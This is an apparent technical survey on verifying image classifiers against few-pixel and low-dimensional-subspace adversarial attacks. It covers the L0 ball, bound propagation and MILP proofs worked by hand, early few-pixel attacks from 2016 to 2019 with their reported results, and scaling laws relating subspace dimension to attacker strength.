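# Verifying image classifiers against attacks on a few pixels or a low-dimensional subspace

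## What a few-pixel attack is and what verification has to prove

A few-pixel attack changes a small number of pixels in an image so that a classifier assigns it to the wrong class. One pixel is sometimes enough. Verification is the attempt to prove that no such change exists for a particular classifier and image.

The same question arises for faults as well as deliberate attacks. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) compares the attack to the failure of individual pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator, or dirt on a windshield. In each case, a small part of the image changes a great deal and the rest stays the same. Most robustness research covers the reverse case, in which every pixel may change but only slightly, and the basic tools of few-pixel verification come from that research.

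The classifiers are neural networks. A network takes the pixel values of an image, scaled to between 0 and 1, and computes a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually applies a ReLU, the function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Papers in the field often use test images from two datasets, MNIST, which contains greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs at 32 by 32 pixels. Both have ten classes.

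The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If a network gives an image 7.1 for "three", 5.6 for "eight" and less for every other digit, the margin is 1.5. The prediction holds as long as the margin stays positive.

### The few-pixel ball

Let x be the original image and t the pixel budget, the largest number of pixels that the attacker may change. The few-pixel ball, also called the L0 ball, is the set

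B(x, t) = { x′ : every value of x′ lies in [0, 1], and x′ differs from x in at most t pixels }.

A network is locally robust at x for the budget t if it predicts the same class for every image in B(x, t). Equivalently, the smallest margin of the original prediction over the ball is positive. Local robustness does not require the prediction to be correct. A network that classifies a seven as a one is still locally robust at that image if it classifies every image in the ball as a one.

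The budget limits how many pixels change but not by how much, so a black pixel may turn white. Limiting the number of changed pixels makes the ball non-convex, whereas most verifiers are designed for convex sets. For example, when t = 1, the ball contains an image with only the top left pixel changed and another with only the bottom right pixel changed, but it does not contain the image halfway between them, which has two changed pixels.

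Each pixel in a colour image holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. Croce and Hein count a pixel once if any of its three numbers changes. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), a verifier for few-pixel attacks, uses the same convention, so a limit of 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 lets the attacker change up to 9 input values. Some tools count the values instead. The attack in *σ-zero* (2024) looks for the change that alters the fewest values, so one pixel altered in all three channels counts as three. Deng and colleagues left that attack out of their CIFAR-10 tests for this reason, and point out that auto_LiRPA, a widely used program for bounding network outputs, also works value by value.

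A change to t values touches at most t pixels, so a proof for t pixels also covers every change to t values, and a successful attack on three values is also a successful attack on at most three pixels. Converting a proof from values to pixels is harder. Covering three colour pixels takes a budget of nine values, so the proof must also rule out changes to one channel in each of nine different pixels, which is far more than robustness to three-pixel changes requires.

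### Fixed and chosen subspaces

Another kind of attacker can only change an image within a fixed subspace, which is a set of pixels or directions chosen in advance. For example, the attacker might change only the pixels in one known column of a faulty sensor, or add combinations of ten given patterns to any image. When the set of pixels is fixed, the possible images form a box where each pixel in the set ranges over [0, 1] and every other pixel keeps its value.

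A few-pixel attacker chooses which pixels to change for each image, and so chooses a new subspace each time. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) covers both this attack and attacks on a fixed subspace with one definition, in which the attacker may change any t pixels from a fixed set of k. If k = t, the attacker is limited to a fixed subspace. If k is the number of pixels in the image, the attacker can change any t pixels, and the set of images it can reach is called the few-pixel ball. This ball is a union of flat pieces, one for each set of t pixels, and each piece has t dimensions in a grey image or 3t in a colour one. On a 28 by 28 grey image with t = 5, each piece has only 5 dimensions, but verification is difficult because there are so many pieces.

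That number is the binomial coefficient "784 choose t", which is 306,936 for two pixels and about 80 million for three. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) gives the next values as 16 billion for four pixels, 2.4 trillion for five and 320 trillion for six, so each further pixel multiplies the count by more than a hundred. A verifier that checked a thousand sets per second would need about 77 years to check every set of five. Each set of five also covers about a trillion possible images, because each pixel can take 256 grey levels.

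Patch attacks avoid this growth because the changed pixels must lie together. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) notes that an n by n patch fits into an m by m image at (m − n + 1)² positions. For a 5 by 5 patch on an MNIST image, that is 24² = 576. The attacker controls 25 pixels, five times as many as in the example above, but the verifier has only 576 boxes to check. If the 25 pixels could lie anywhere, there would be about 10⁴⁷ possible sets. A proof for the square patch also covers any smaller or irregular shape that fits inside it, since the attacker may leave some of the 25 pixels unchanged.

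### Attacks bound robust accuracy from above, proofs from below

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly both as given and under every allowed change. Computing it exactly requires determining for every image whether any allowed change causes a misclassification. This is rarely feasible, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy.

An attack searches for a change that breaks the prediction. If it finds one, the image is not robust. If it finds none, a better attack might still succeed. The share of images that no known attack breaks, called the attack bound, can therefore overstate robust accuracy but never understate it. Chiang and colleagues showed how large the overstatement can be by testing Local Gradient Smoothing, a published defence against patches that dampens the parts of an image where pixel values jump abruptly. Classifiers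 with this defence kept an accuracy of 78% against a standard attack with patches of 42 by 42 pixels. When they adapted the attack to account for the smoothing, accuracy fell to 14% with the same classifier and patch size.

The verified share is the share of images for which a verifier finds a proof of robustness. It can only understate robust accuracy, because an image without a proof may still be robust. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measured the errors of both attacks and proofs on MNIST, for an attacker who may change every pixel by a limited amount. With a limit of 0.4 per pixel, one network's exact robust accuracy was 51.0%. A strong gradient-based attack gave an attack bound of 60.8%, and the best earlier proof method gave a verified share of 37.5%. The attack's error matters more for safety, because it overstated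 the network's robustness.

For few-pixel attacks the two bounds move apart as the budget grows. Deng and colleagues first ran an attack on 100 MNIST images and then tried to verify those that survived, with a limit of half an hour per image. For a fully connected network with 512 neurons, which classified all 100 images correctly, their counts give these bounds:

| Pixel budget | Attack bound | Verified share |
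|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 72% | 70% |
| 5 | 57% | 52% |
| 6 | 46% | 29% |

At three pixels the bounds meet, so robust accuracy on these images is exactly 90%. At six pixels it is between 29% and 46%. These figures come from 100 images, and even with a random sample of that size, robust accuracy on the whole test set could differ by about ten percentage points.

A verifier can offer two guarantees, soundness and completeness. It is sound if every image it reports as robust is robust. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, so soundness alone does not make a verifier useful. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case, either by proving that the image is robust or by finding an altered image that changes the prediction. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier also leaves some cases open when the user sets a time limit, though a longer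 limit will settle more of them. The guarantees can also depend on other software. FocusBranch's soundness theorem assumes that the optimisation program it calls is sound, and its completeness theorem assumes that this program is both sound and complete.

### Linear bound propagation by hand

A box verifier checks all images in which each pixel lies within its own interval. Most box verifiers are sound but incomplete, and many use linear bound propagation.

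Suppose that the attacker may change two pixels, p and q, and that all other pixels keep their values, so that their effect is already part of the constants. The network has one ReLU and two classes:

z = p + q − 1

h = max(0, z)

score of class A = p + 0.6

score of class B = h

In the original image p and q are both 0.5. Then z and h are 0, class A scores 1.1, class B scores 0, and the network predicts A. The verifier has to show that the margin, p + 0.6 − h, stays positive for all p and q between 0 and 1.

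The simplest approach is interval bound propagation, which carries a lowest and a highest value for each quantity through the network. Here z lies between −1 and 1, so h lies between 0 and 1, and the score of A lies between 0.6 and 1.6. Subtracting the highest h from the lowest score of A gives 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the proof fails. It fails because the calculation combines two extremes that cannot occur together. The score of A is lowest when p = 0, while h reaches 1 only when p = 1.

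Linear bound propagation keeps track of such dependences by bounding each quantity with a linear function of the pixels. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, give the rules in a method called CROWN. Let l and u be the lowest and highest possible values of z. If l is at least 0, the ReLU changes nothing, and if u is at most 0, its output is always 0. Neither case needs an approximation. If l is negative and u positive, the ReLU is unstable, and two straight lines enclose it:

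- above, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the line that joins the two ends of the curve;
- below, h ≥ sz, with a slope s between 0 and 1. CROWN takes s = 1 when u is at least as large as −l and s = 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the line and the curve smallest.

In the example l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is h ≤ (z + 1)/2. Since h enters the margin with a minus sign, a lower bound on the margin calls for the upper line. Substituting z = p + q − 1 turns the line into h ≤ (p + q)/2, and therefore

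margin ≥ p + 0.6 − (p + q)/2 = 0.6 + p/2 − q/2.

A linear function takes its minimum over a box at a corner, and the sign of each coefficient determines which corner. Here the corner is p = 0 and q = 1, where the bound equals 0.1, so the margin is positive everywhere in the box and the proof is complete.

In a deeper network, the verifier applies the same substitution one layer at a time, starting at the output and working back. It replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient, until the expression contains only pixels. It needs l and u for every neuron to draw the lines, so it first runs the procedure for each earlier layer in turn. For m layers of n neurons, the running time grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues report a time of about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

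The verifier gains this speed by giving up completeness. If the constant in the score of A were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the linear bound would be −0.1, although the true smallest margin would be 0.4. The prediction would still be safe, but the verifier could only return "unknown".

### The same ReLU as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program (MILP) removes the approximation. It is a list of linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole values, and a solver finds the best solution that satisfies all of them. Tjeng and colleagues encode an unstable ReLU with one additional variable a, which works as a switch:

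h ≤ z − l(1 − a),  h ≥ z,  h ≤ ua,  h ≥ 0,  a = 0 or 1.

With l = −1 and u = 1, the first constraint is h ≤ z + 1 − a and the third is h ≤ a. If a = 0, the third and fourth constraints force h = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the first two constraints force h = z, and the fourth requires z ≥ 0. Together, the two cases give exactly the points on the ReLU's graph.

The solver minimises the margin with the switch off and with it on. In the harder version of the example, the constant is 0.4. When the switch is off, the margin is p + 0.4, which is at least 0.4. When the switch is on, the margin is p + 0.4 − (p + q − 1) = 1.4 − q, which is also at least 0.4, with the minimum at q = 1. Because the minimum is positive in both cases, the MILP proves that the prediction cannot change, which the linear bounds could not prove. If the minimum had been negative, the solver would have returned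 values of p and q that change the prediction.

The linear bound is less precise than the encoding only because it doesn't require the switch a to be exactly 0 or 1. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, adding the constraints h ≤ z + 1 − a and h ≤ a gives h ≤ (z + 1)/2, which is CROWN's upper line.

In the worst case, a solver has to try all 2ⁿ settings of n switches, but only unstable ReLUs need a switch. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks that had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each, but were trained differently. One had 121 unstable ReLUs on average, and verifying it took 3.5 seconds per image; the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. Enlarging the attacker's subspace can add switches, because each further pixel that may range over [0, 1] widens the range of the neurons it feeds, so more of them can cross zero.

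### Why one box for the whole image proves nothing

A box verifier cannot handle the few-pixel ball directly by checking the smallest box that contains it, because that box is the set of all possible images, whatever the original image and even when the budget is one pixel. Some image in the ball has its first pixel at 0 and another has it at 1, so the box must give that pixel the full range. The same holds for every other pixel.

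That box contains a picture of every digit. A network that recognises more than one class cannot give all those images the same label, so the statement to be proved is false, and no sound verifier will prove it, even with better bounds or more time. An exact solver would return a counterexample with hundreds of changed pixels, which does not show whether an attacker limited to five could succeed.

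Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen derive the volume of the convex hull of the few-pixel ball, the smallest convex set that contains the ball. By their formula, for a 28 by 28 image and a budget of five pixels, the hull occupies less than one part in 10¹³⁸² of the box's volume.

A box works when most of the image stays fixed. Together, the boxes for every set of t pixels cover the ball exactly, so a verifier that proves robustness on each box has proved local robustness. Shapira and colleagues consider this approach infeasible in practice when t is above two.

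## The first few-pixel attacks, 2016 to 2019

Researchers built few-pixel attacks years before they could verify a network against them, because an attacker needs to find only one set of pixels that works, while a verifier has to rule out every set. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how fast each class score changes as a pixel changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the outputs. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class.

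### The saliency-map attack

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), presented at a security conference in 2016, introduced a white-box, targeted attack that chooses pixels two at a time. For each pair, the attack computes α, the combined rate at which the two pixels raise the output for the target class, and β, their combined effect on the outputs for all other classes. Among the pairs with α above 0 and β below 0, it selects the one with the largest −αβ and sets both pixels to full brightness. It then recomputes the rates for the altered image and repeats until the network predicts the target class or the attack reaches its pixel limit.

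The attack uses pairs of pixels because one pixel can make up for a flaw in the other. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a rate of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the other classes, and a second pixel has −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, since the first raises the other classes and the second lowers the target. Together they give α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair qualifies.

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST digits. They tried to turn each of 30,000 images into each of the nine other digits by changing at most 14.5% of the 784 pixels, or 112 pixels. The attack succeeded in 97.1% of these 270,000 attempts and took less than a second per attempt. Successful attempts changed 32 pixels on average. In a separate test, people correctly named about 90% of the altered digits when the attack had changed less than about 14%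 of the pixels, compared with 95% of the unaltered digits.

The average of 32 pixels overstates how many an attacker needs to change, because the search never undoes a change, even if later changes make it unnecessary. The method also needs much more computation on large images, since an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, roughly 4,100 times as many as an MNIST image.

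### The one-pixel attack

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, tested whether changing a single pixel could change a network's prediction. They picked pixels at random and gave them extreme values. At the most extreme setting, almost 80% of the pixels they tried in CIFAR-10 images changed the prediction. However, some of these values were outside the valid range for an image, so the result does not show that the networks were vulnerable within the few-pixel ball. Their second attack used only valid values and searched around the pixels that had worked best in the previous round. It needed to change about 30 pixels per CIFAR-10 image.

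In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) found legal one-pixel changes with differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of candidate solutions without using gradients. Each candidate consists of five numbers: a pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In each round, it creates 400 new ones by combining the numbers of randomly chosen candidates, and a new candidate replaces its parent if it gives the target class a higher probability. The search runs for at most 100 rounds, so it tests up to about 40,000 altered images.

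The best-known results come from a version of the CIFAR-10 test set published by Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. It contains images with blurring, rotation, stray bad pixels and other alterations. Su and colleagues also attacked the original test set, and used random one-pixel changes as a baseline on the Kaggle images. The table gives the share of images for which each search found a change that worked:

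| Network | Kaggle images | Kaggle images, random changes | Original CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

Unlike the tests on original images, the Kaggle tests included images that the network already misclassified, but this explains only a small part of the gap. The all-convolutional network was 86.9% accurate on the Kaggle images, so even if every misclassified image counted as a success, the attack would still have succeeded on about 64% of the others. Su and colleagues suggest that the attack was harder on the original images because the networks classified them more accurately and with more confidence. The better estimate of one-pixel vulnerability for clean photographs is therefore 23% to 35%. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning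 in Computer Vision* (2018) had spread an early figure of 71%.

The attack needed 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations of the network on average to make it misclassify a CIFAR-10 image. On the Kaggle images, changing three pixels instead of one raised the attack's success rate against the all-convolutional network from 68.7% to 86.5%.

### SparseFool

Finding the smallest number of pixels that changes a prediction is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In *SparseFool* (2018), Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard replaced this with the easier problem of minimising the sum of the changes instead of their number. Its solutions tend to concentrate the change in a few places.

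SparseFool is a white-box attack. It first uses an older attack, DeepFool, to find a nearby point on the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another. It then treats the boundary as flat around that point, so each input value has a fixed effect per unit of change. SparseFool changes the value with the largest effect until the image reaches the boundary or the value reaches its legal limit. If the value reaches its limit first, SparseFool moves on to the value with the next largest effect.

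For example, suppose the weighted changes must add up to 1 and the two largest weights are 2 and 1. If the first value can rise by only 0.3, it contributes 0.6, and the second value must rise by 0.4. If the real boundary curves away and the prediction stays the same, SparseFool computes a new flat approximation from the altered image and repeats the procedure.

The legal limits on pixel values matter a great deal when only a few pixels change. A simpler version of the attack did not enforce them and fooled a VGG-16 network on almost 100% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When Modas and colleagues clipped the altered values to the legal range, the success rate fell to 13%.

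They then compared SparseFool with the two earlier attacks on the same networks. They extended the one-pixel attack by raising its budget one pixel at a time until it succeeded, and ran it on only 100 images because it was slow. The table converts their median percentages into pixels:

| Dataset and network | SparseFool | Saliency-map attack | One-pixel attack, extended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 13 pixels, 0.14 s | 38 pixels, 0.66 s | 74 pixels, 310 s |
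| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 11 pixels, 0.34 s | 23 pixels, 6.3 s | 1.5 pixels, 103 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 13 pixels, 0.69 s | 40 pixels, 8.7 s | 2 pixels, 167 s |

SparseFool changed the prediction on at least 99.9% of the images in each row. That rate alone is a poor measure of robustness, because the attack could change as many pixels as it needed. On CIFAR-10, it typically changed 11 to 13 pixels where two were enough. Modas and colleagues acknowledge that its solutions are often not the smallest, and accept this in exchange for speed.

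### CornerSearch and PGD0

Croce and Hein introduced one black-box and one white-box attack in 2019. The black-box attack, CornerSearch, first tests every pixel on its own at extreme values. These are black and white for a grey image, and the eight corners of the colour cube for a colour image, where red, green and blue are each at their minimum or maximum. This takes 1,568 modified images per image for MNIST and 8,192 for CIFAR-10. If none changes the prediction, CornerSearch ranks the single-pixel changes by how far each moves the scores towards a wrong class.

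It then combines changes from the top of the ranking. From a list of N changes, it draws the i-th with probability (2N − 2i + 1)/N². When N = 100, the first change has a probability of about 2% and the last 0.01%. For each number of pixels, starting with two, it tries 1,000 combinations per class before allowing another pixel.

CornerSearch was tested on two Network in Network classifiers, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it caused the classifier to mislabel 97.4% of the images it had classified correctly, changing a median of 7 pixels and taking 9.8 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 99.6% of such images, with a median of 2 pixels and 3.6 seconds per image. On the same two networks, SparseFool needed a median of 12 pixels, and the saliency-map attack needed 46 or 47.

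The white-box attack, PGD0, takes a fixed pixel budget k and adapts projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly moves an image in the direction that increases the classifier's error and then returns it to the allowed set. PGD0 moves all pixels along the gradient, clips their values to the legal range, keeps roughly the k pixels that have moved furthest and resets the rest to their original values. A run for one budget took 0.06 seconds per MNIST image and 0.19 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. On MNIST, PGD0 caused more images to be misclassified than CornerSearch did for budgets of four pixels or more.

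Croce and Hein also limited both attacks to changes that are hard to see, by allowing larger changes where neighbouring pixels already vary. With budgets of 50 pixels on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, the better attack succeeded on about 50% to 70% of the images for ordinary networks. These altered images lie inside the few-pixel ball for the same budget, so proving a network robust across that ball would also rule out these attacks.

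### What a failed attack leaves open

Croce and Hein ran several attacks on MNIST networks with different training. Some of the networks had undergone adversarial training, in which the training images include attacked ones. The table shows the share of 500 test images that remained correctly classified when each attack could change 15 pixels:

| Training | SparseFool | PGD0 | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
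| Ordinary | 41.2% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Against small changes to every pixel | 96.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Against changes of limited total (Euclidean) size | 85.0% | 34.0% | 55.4% |
| Against PGD0 | 63.6% | 74.6% | 39.8% |

Tested only with SparseFool, the second network would have looked almost fully robust, although CornerSearch broke every image. No attack was the strongest on all four networks. The network trained against PGD0 looked most robust when tested with PGD0, and CornerSearch broke many of the images that PGD0 had missed.

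Gradient-based attacks fail partly because a gradient describes only very small changes, whereas a few-pixel attacker may turn a black pixel white. For example, the small network from the section on linear bounds has a margin of p + 0.6 − max(0, p + q − 1). At p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, the ReLU outputs 0 and the gradient for q is also 0, but raising q to 1 cuts the margin from 1.1 to 0.6.

CornerSearch doesn't use gradients, but it can miss pixels that have little effect alone and a large effect together. It also tests at most 10,000 of the about 77 trillion ways to set five pixels of an MNIST image to black or white (2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, with 32 settings each), and it doesn't test intermediate greys.

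Testing every possible one-pixel change to an MNIST image is feasible. There are 784 positions and 256 grey levels, which give about 200,000 images, and checking them all determines whether the classifier is robust to one-pixel changes at that precision. A CIFAR-10 image has about 17 billion possible combinations of pixel position and colour, so a one-pixel attack that tests 40,000 of them and fails cannot prove robustness.

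The early figures are therefore only attack bounds for particular networks, and later attacks have lowered such bounds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that, on a set of CIFAR-10 models, PGD0 and the later attack σ-zero leave 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images unbroken as sparse-AutoAttack, a newer combination of attacks.

### Five pixels at different resolutions

Five pixels make up 0.64% of an MNIST image and 0.49% of a CIFAR-10 image, but only 0.01% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, a common size for ImageNet classifiers. If a speck of dirt covers five pixels in a 32 by 32 photograph, it would cover about 245 in a 224 by 224 photograph of the same scene, because each pixel of the smaller image corresponds to a 7 by 7 block in the larger one.

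Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan found fewer influential single pixels in 96-by-96-pixel images than in CIFAR-10 images, and suggested that each pixel matters less at higher resolution. For ImageNet, they changed 50 pixels at a time. Croce and Hein's CornerSearch also needed more pixels on larger images, with a median of 50 on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, compared with 2 on CIFAR-10. However, the median was a smaller share of the image on ImageNet (0.1%) than on CIFAR-10 (0.2%). Neither a fixed number nor a fixed percentage of pixels therefore represents the same level of threat at every resolution, although these tests also differed in their networks and classes.

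Larger images also make the attacks less thorough or require more computation. Su and colleagues fooled the AlexNet network on 16% of 150 ImageNet images by changing one pixel. They kept the search settings from CIFAR-10 although the images had 50 times as many pixels, so the lower success rate may partly reflect a weaker search. CornerSearch took 953 seconds per image on the nine-class version of ImageNet, compared with 17 for SparseFool and 13 for one run of PGD0. *Sparse-RS* (2020), which introduced a faster random search, reports that CornerSearch's first stage alone needs 401,408 queries for a 224 by 224 pixel image.

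The number of pixel sets a verifier must cover grows much faster than the number of pixels. A 224 by 224 image has 64 times as many pixels as an MNIST image, but about a billion times as many sets of five pixels.

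## How the dimension of the subspace sets the attacker's strength, 2016 to 2026

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers derived how much weaker an attacker is when it can change only part of an image instead of all of it, and they tested the result on neural networks. They mostly studied fixed subspaces drawn at random, and they limited the size of the change as well as its location. A few-pixel attacker has more freedom because it can choose the best pixels for each image and set them to any value in their range.

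Here d is the number of values in the image, m is the dimension of the subspace, and ε is the size of the largest change the attacker may make. The size of a change can be its largest absolute entry (the ℓ∞ norm), its Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm), or the sum of its absolute entries (the ℓ1 norm). In general, the ℓp norm of a change δ is (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), and the ℓ∞ norm is its limit as p grows.

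### The law for a linear classifier

A small change δ alters the margin by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, where g is the gradient of the margin. For a linear classifier this is exact. Suppose that the attacker may change only the values in a set S and wants to lower the margin as far as possible. The best change depends on how the limit ε measures size:

| Limit on the change | Best change within S | Fall in the margin |
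|---|---|---|
| No value moves by more than ε (p = ∞) | Move every value by ε, against the sign of its gradient entry | ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries in S |
| Euclidean length at most ε (p = 2) | Move directly against the gradient | ε times the Euclidean length of the gradient in S |
| Absolute changes add up to at most ε (p = 1) | Spend the whole allowance on the value with the largest absolute gradient entry | ε times that entry |

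In each row the fall equals ε‖g_S‖_q, where g_S is the part of the gradient that lies in S and ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The smallest change that reduces a margin M to zero therefore has size M/‖g_S‖_q. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) prove this as a lemma in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*

For example, an image might have four values, with gradient entries of 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 on the change to each value. An attacker who controls all four values can lower the margin by 0.5. The attacker can lower it by 0.35 with only the first two values and by 0.15 with only the last two. The average over all six pairs is 0.25, half of the full effect.

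The same averaging works for any d and m. If S is a random set of m values, each gradient entry falls in it with probability m/d, so on average S contains a share m/d of the sum Σ|gᵢ|^q. Taking the q-th root gives

‖g_S‖_q ≈ (m/d)^(1/q) ‖g‖_q.

For an attacker who controls a random 1/64 of the values, the effect therefore shrinks 64-fold under the ℓ∞ limit and eightfold under the Euclidean limit. The formula cannot be right under the ℓ1 limit, where the exponent 1/q is zero and the dimension would not matter. A small random set usually misses the largest gradient entry, which weakens the attack.

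Godfrey and colleagues write the formula as an equality for the average norm, but for q above 1 it is exact only for the average of the q-th power. The difference is small when many values contribute to the gradient and large when few do. If only one gradient entry is non-zero, a random 1/64 of the values includes it one time in 64, so the average effect under the Euclidean limit is 1/64 of the full effect, while the formula gives 1/8.

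### How much longer a fooling change becomes

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already derived the Euclidean case. They compared the shortest change in any direction that fools a classifier with the shortest one inside a random subspace. Each subspace is spanned by m random directions that each mix all the pixels, so the result does not depend on how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixels. A random m-dimensional subspace contains about √(m/d) of the length of any given vector, including the gradient. The attacker therefore makes only that fraction of the progress per unit of change, and the shortest change that fools the classifier is about √(d/m) times as long.

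A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values. In a random subspace with m = 48 dimensions, d/m is 64 and the factor is 8. If a change of length 0.2 is enough in the full space, the attacker typically needs a length of about 1.6 in the subspace. For a linear classifier with ten classes, the theorem bounds the factor between about 5.8 and 13.2 with a probability of at least 90%. This range narrows as m grows.

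The boundary between two classes in a neural network is curved, and a longer path gives the curve more room to bend away from the attacker. Fawzi and colleagues therefore require the boundary to be nearly flat. Their measure of curvature uses balls that touch the boundary at one point and lie entirely on one side of it. At each point they take the largest such ball on each side and keep the smaller of the two radii. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius found anywhere on the boundary, so a flat boundary has κ = 0. If r is the distance from the image to the boundary, the condition is

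κr ≤ (0.2/ζ)(m/d),

where ζ is a constant above 1 that approaches 1 as m grows. The condition must hold for the boundary with every class that is close enough to matter. In the example with 48 dimensions, a 90% guarantee requires the smallest radius to be at least about 980 times the distance to the boundary. The theorem then puts the factor between about 5 and 20.

The networks in their experiments followed the formula much more closely than these bounds require. Fawzi and colleagues searched for both changes on 1,000 images per network and divided the measured factor by √(d/m). For LeNet on CIFAR-10 with d/m = 64, the example above, this ratio averaged 1.06 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the average factor was about 8.5. Across four networks, two of them for ImageNet, and for subspaces with as few as d/100 dimensions, the average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10.

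Individual images vary more. For LeNet on MNIST, the standard deviation reached 0.34 at d/100, where the subspace has only about eight dimensions. The search was also approximate, so both lengths may exceed the true minimum. Fawzi and colleagues inspected two-dimensional slices of the boundary instead of measuring κ, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. The boundary looked almost flat in these slices, except where the boundaries of different classes met. The experiments therefore support the square-root rule directly but the curvature condition only indirectly.

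The rule also held roughly for a subspace that was not fully random. Fawzi and colleagues built one from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. Its d/m was 228, for which the formula gives a factor of about 15. They found a combination of the words, too faint to see, that made a network label a flower as a pineapple.

### From distances to success rates

Godfrey and colleagues extended the rule from distances to attack success rates, and from the Euclidean norm to other norms. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. For each image they drew a random set of input values, ran 16 steps of projected gradient descent on those values only, and recorded whether the network misclassified the result. They repeated this for combinations of m and ε, using up to 32 values of each on MNIST and CIFAR-10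 and 8 of each on ImageNet, where they used 10,000 images.

Under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, the curves of success rate against ε for different m nearly coincide once ε is replaced by ε(m/d)^(1/q), so the success rate depends almost entirely on this one quantity. This held for all three networks, and for MNIST it also held with random directions in place of random input values. For example, an attacker who can change a quarter of the input values, with four times the ℓ∞ limit, does about as well as one who can change the whole image.

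The match is visible in the plots, but Godfrey and colleagues don't quantify it. Their success rate also counts images that the network misclassifies without any attack. The ResNet50 was 72.8% accurate, so its curves start at about 27%.

This lets a user estimate the success rate of a subspace attack from attacks on the whole image. The user attacks the whole image at several limits, plots the success rates, and reads the curve at ε(m/d)^(1/q), where ε is the subspace attack's limit. For example, an attacker may be able to change 50 of a model's 500 inputs, each by up to 0.08. Under the ℓ∞ limit the exponent is 1, so the estimate is the success rate of a full attack that changes every input by up to 0.008. If the subspace attack instead has a Euclidean limit of 1, the corresponding full attack has a limit of about 0.32.

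The estimate is an average over random sets of inputs. A particular set, such as one faulty sensor column that crosses the middle of every digit, may have much larger gradient entries than a random set of the same size. In that case it is safer to compute the gradient on that set or attack it directly. The estimate is also only as reliable as the attack used to produce the curve. Godfrey and colleagues found that some standard step sizes were too small for the attack to use its full allowance ε, so they had to adjust the step size to the dimension.

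The rescaling partly failed under the ℓ1 limit. The curves for large subspaces overlapped without rescaling, as an exponent of zero implies, but those for small subspaces did not. Godfrey and colleagues tried another estimate, which treats the gradient entries as normally distributed and compares the expected largest entry among m values with the expected largest among d. For 7 values out of 784, this estimate gives the attacker about 45% of the full effect, compared with 9% under the square-root rule for Euclidean changes. On MNIST, it worked better for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some success rates fell as ε rose, which suggests that the attack had problems.

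The failure matters for few-pixel attacks because the ℓ1 limit is the closest of the three to a limit on the number of pixels, which is why SparseFool minimises the ℓ1 norm. Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker's strength depends on a few extreme gradient entries, and an average over many entries predicts them poorly.

### Black-box attacks and guaranteed fooling rates

Research on black-box attacks had meanwhile shown that attackers can succeed while searching only a few dimensions. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) reports that SimBA, a 2019 attack that changes randomly chosen values, needs as few as 1,665 of the roughly 150,000 values in an ImageNet image and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. For that fraction, about 1.1%, the square-root rule gives a fooling change about 9.5 times as long as the shortest one in the full space, which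 can still be small because the shortest one is often tiny.

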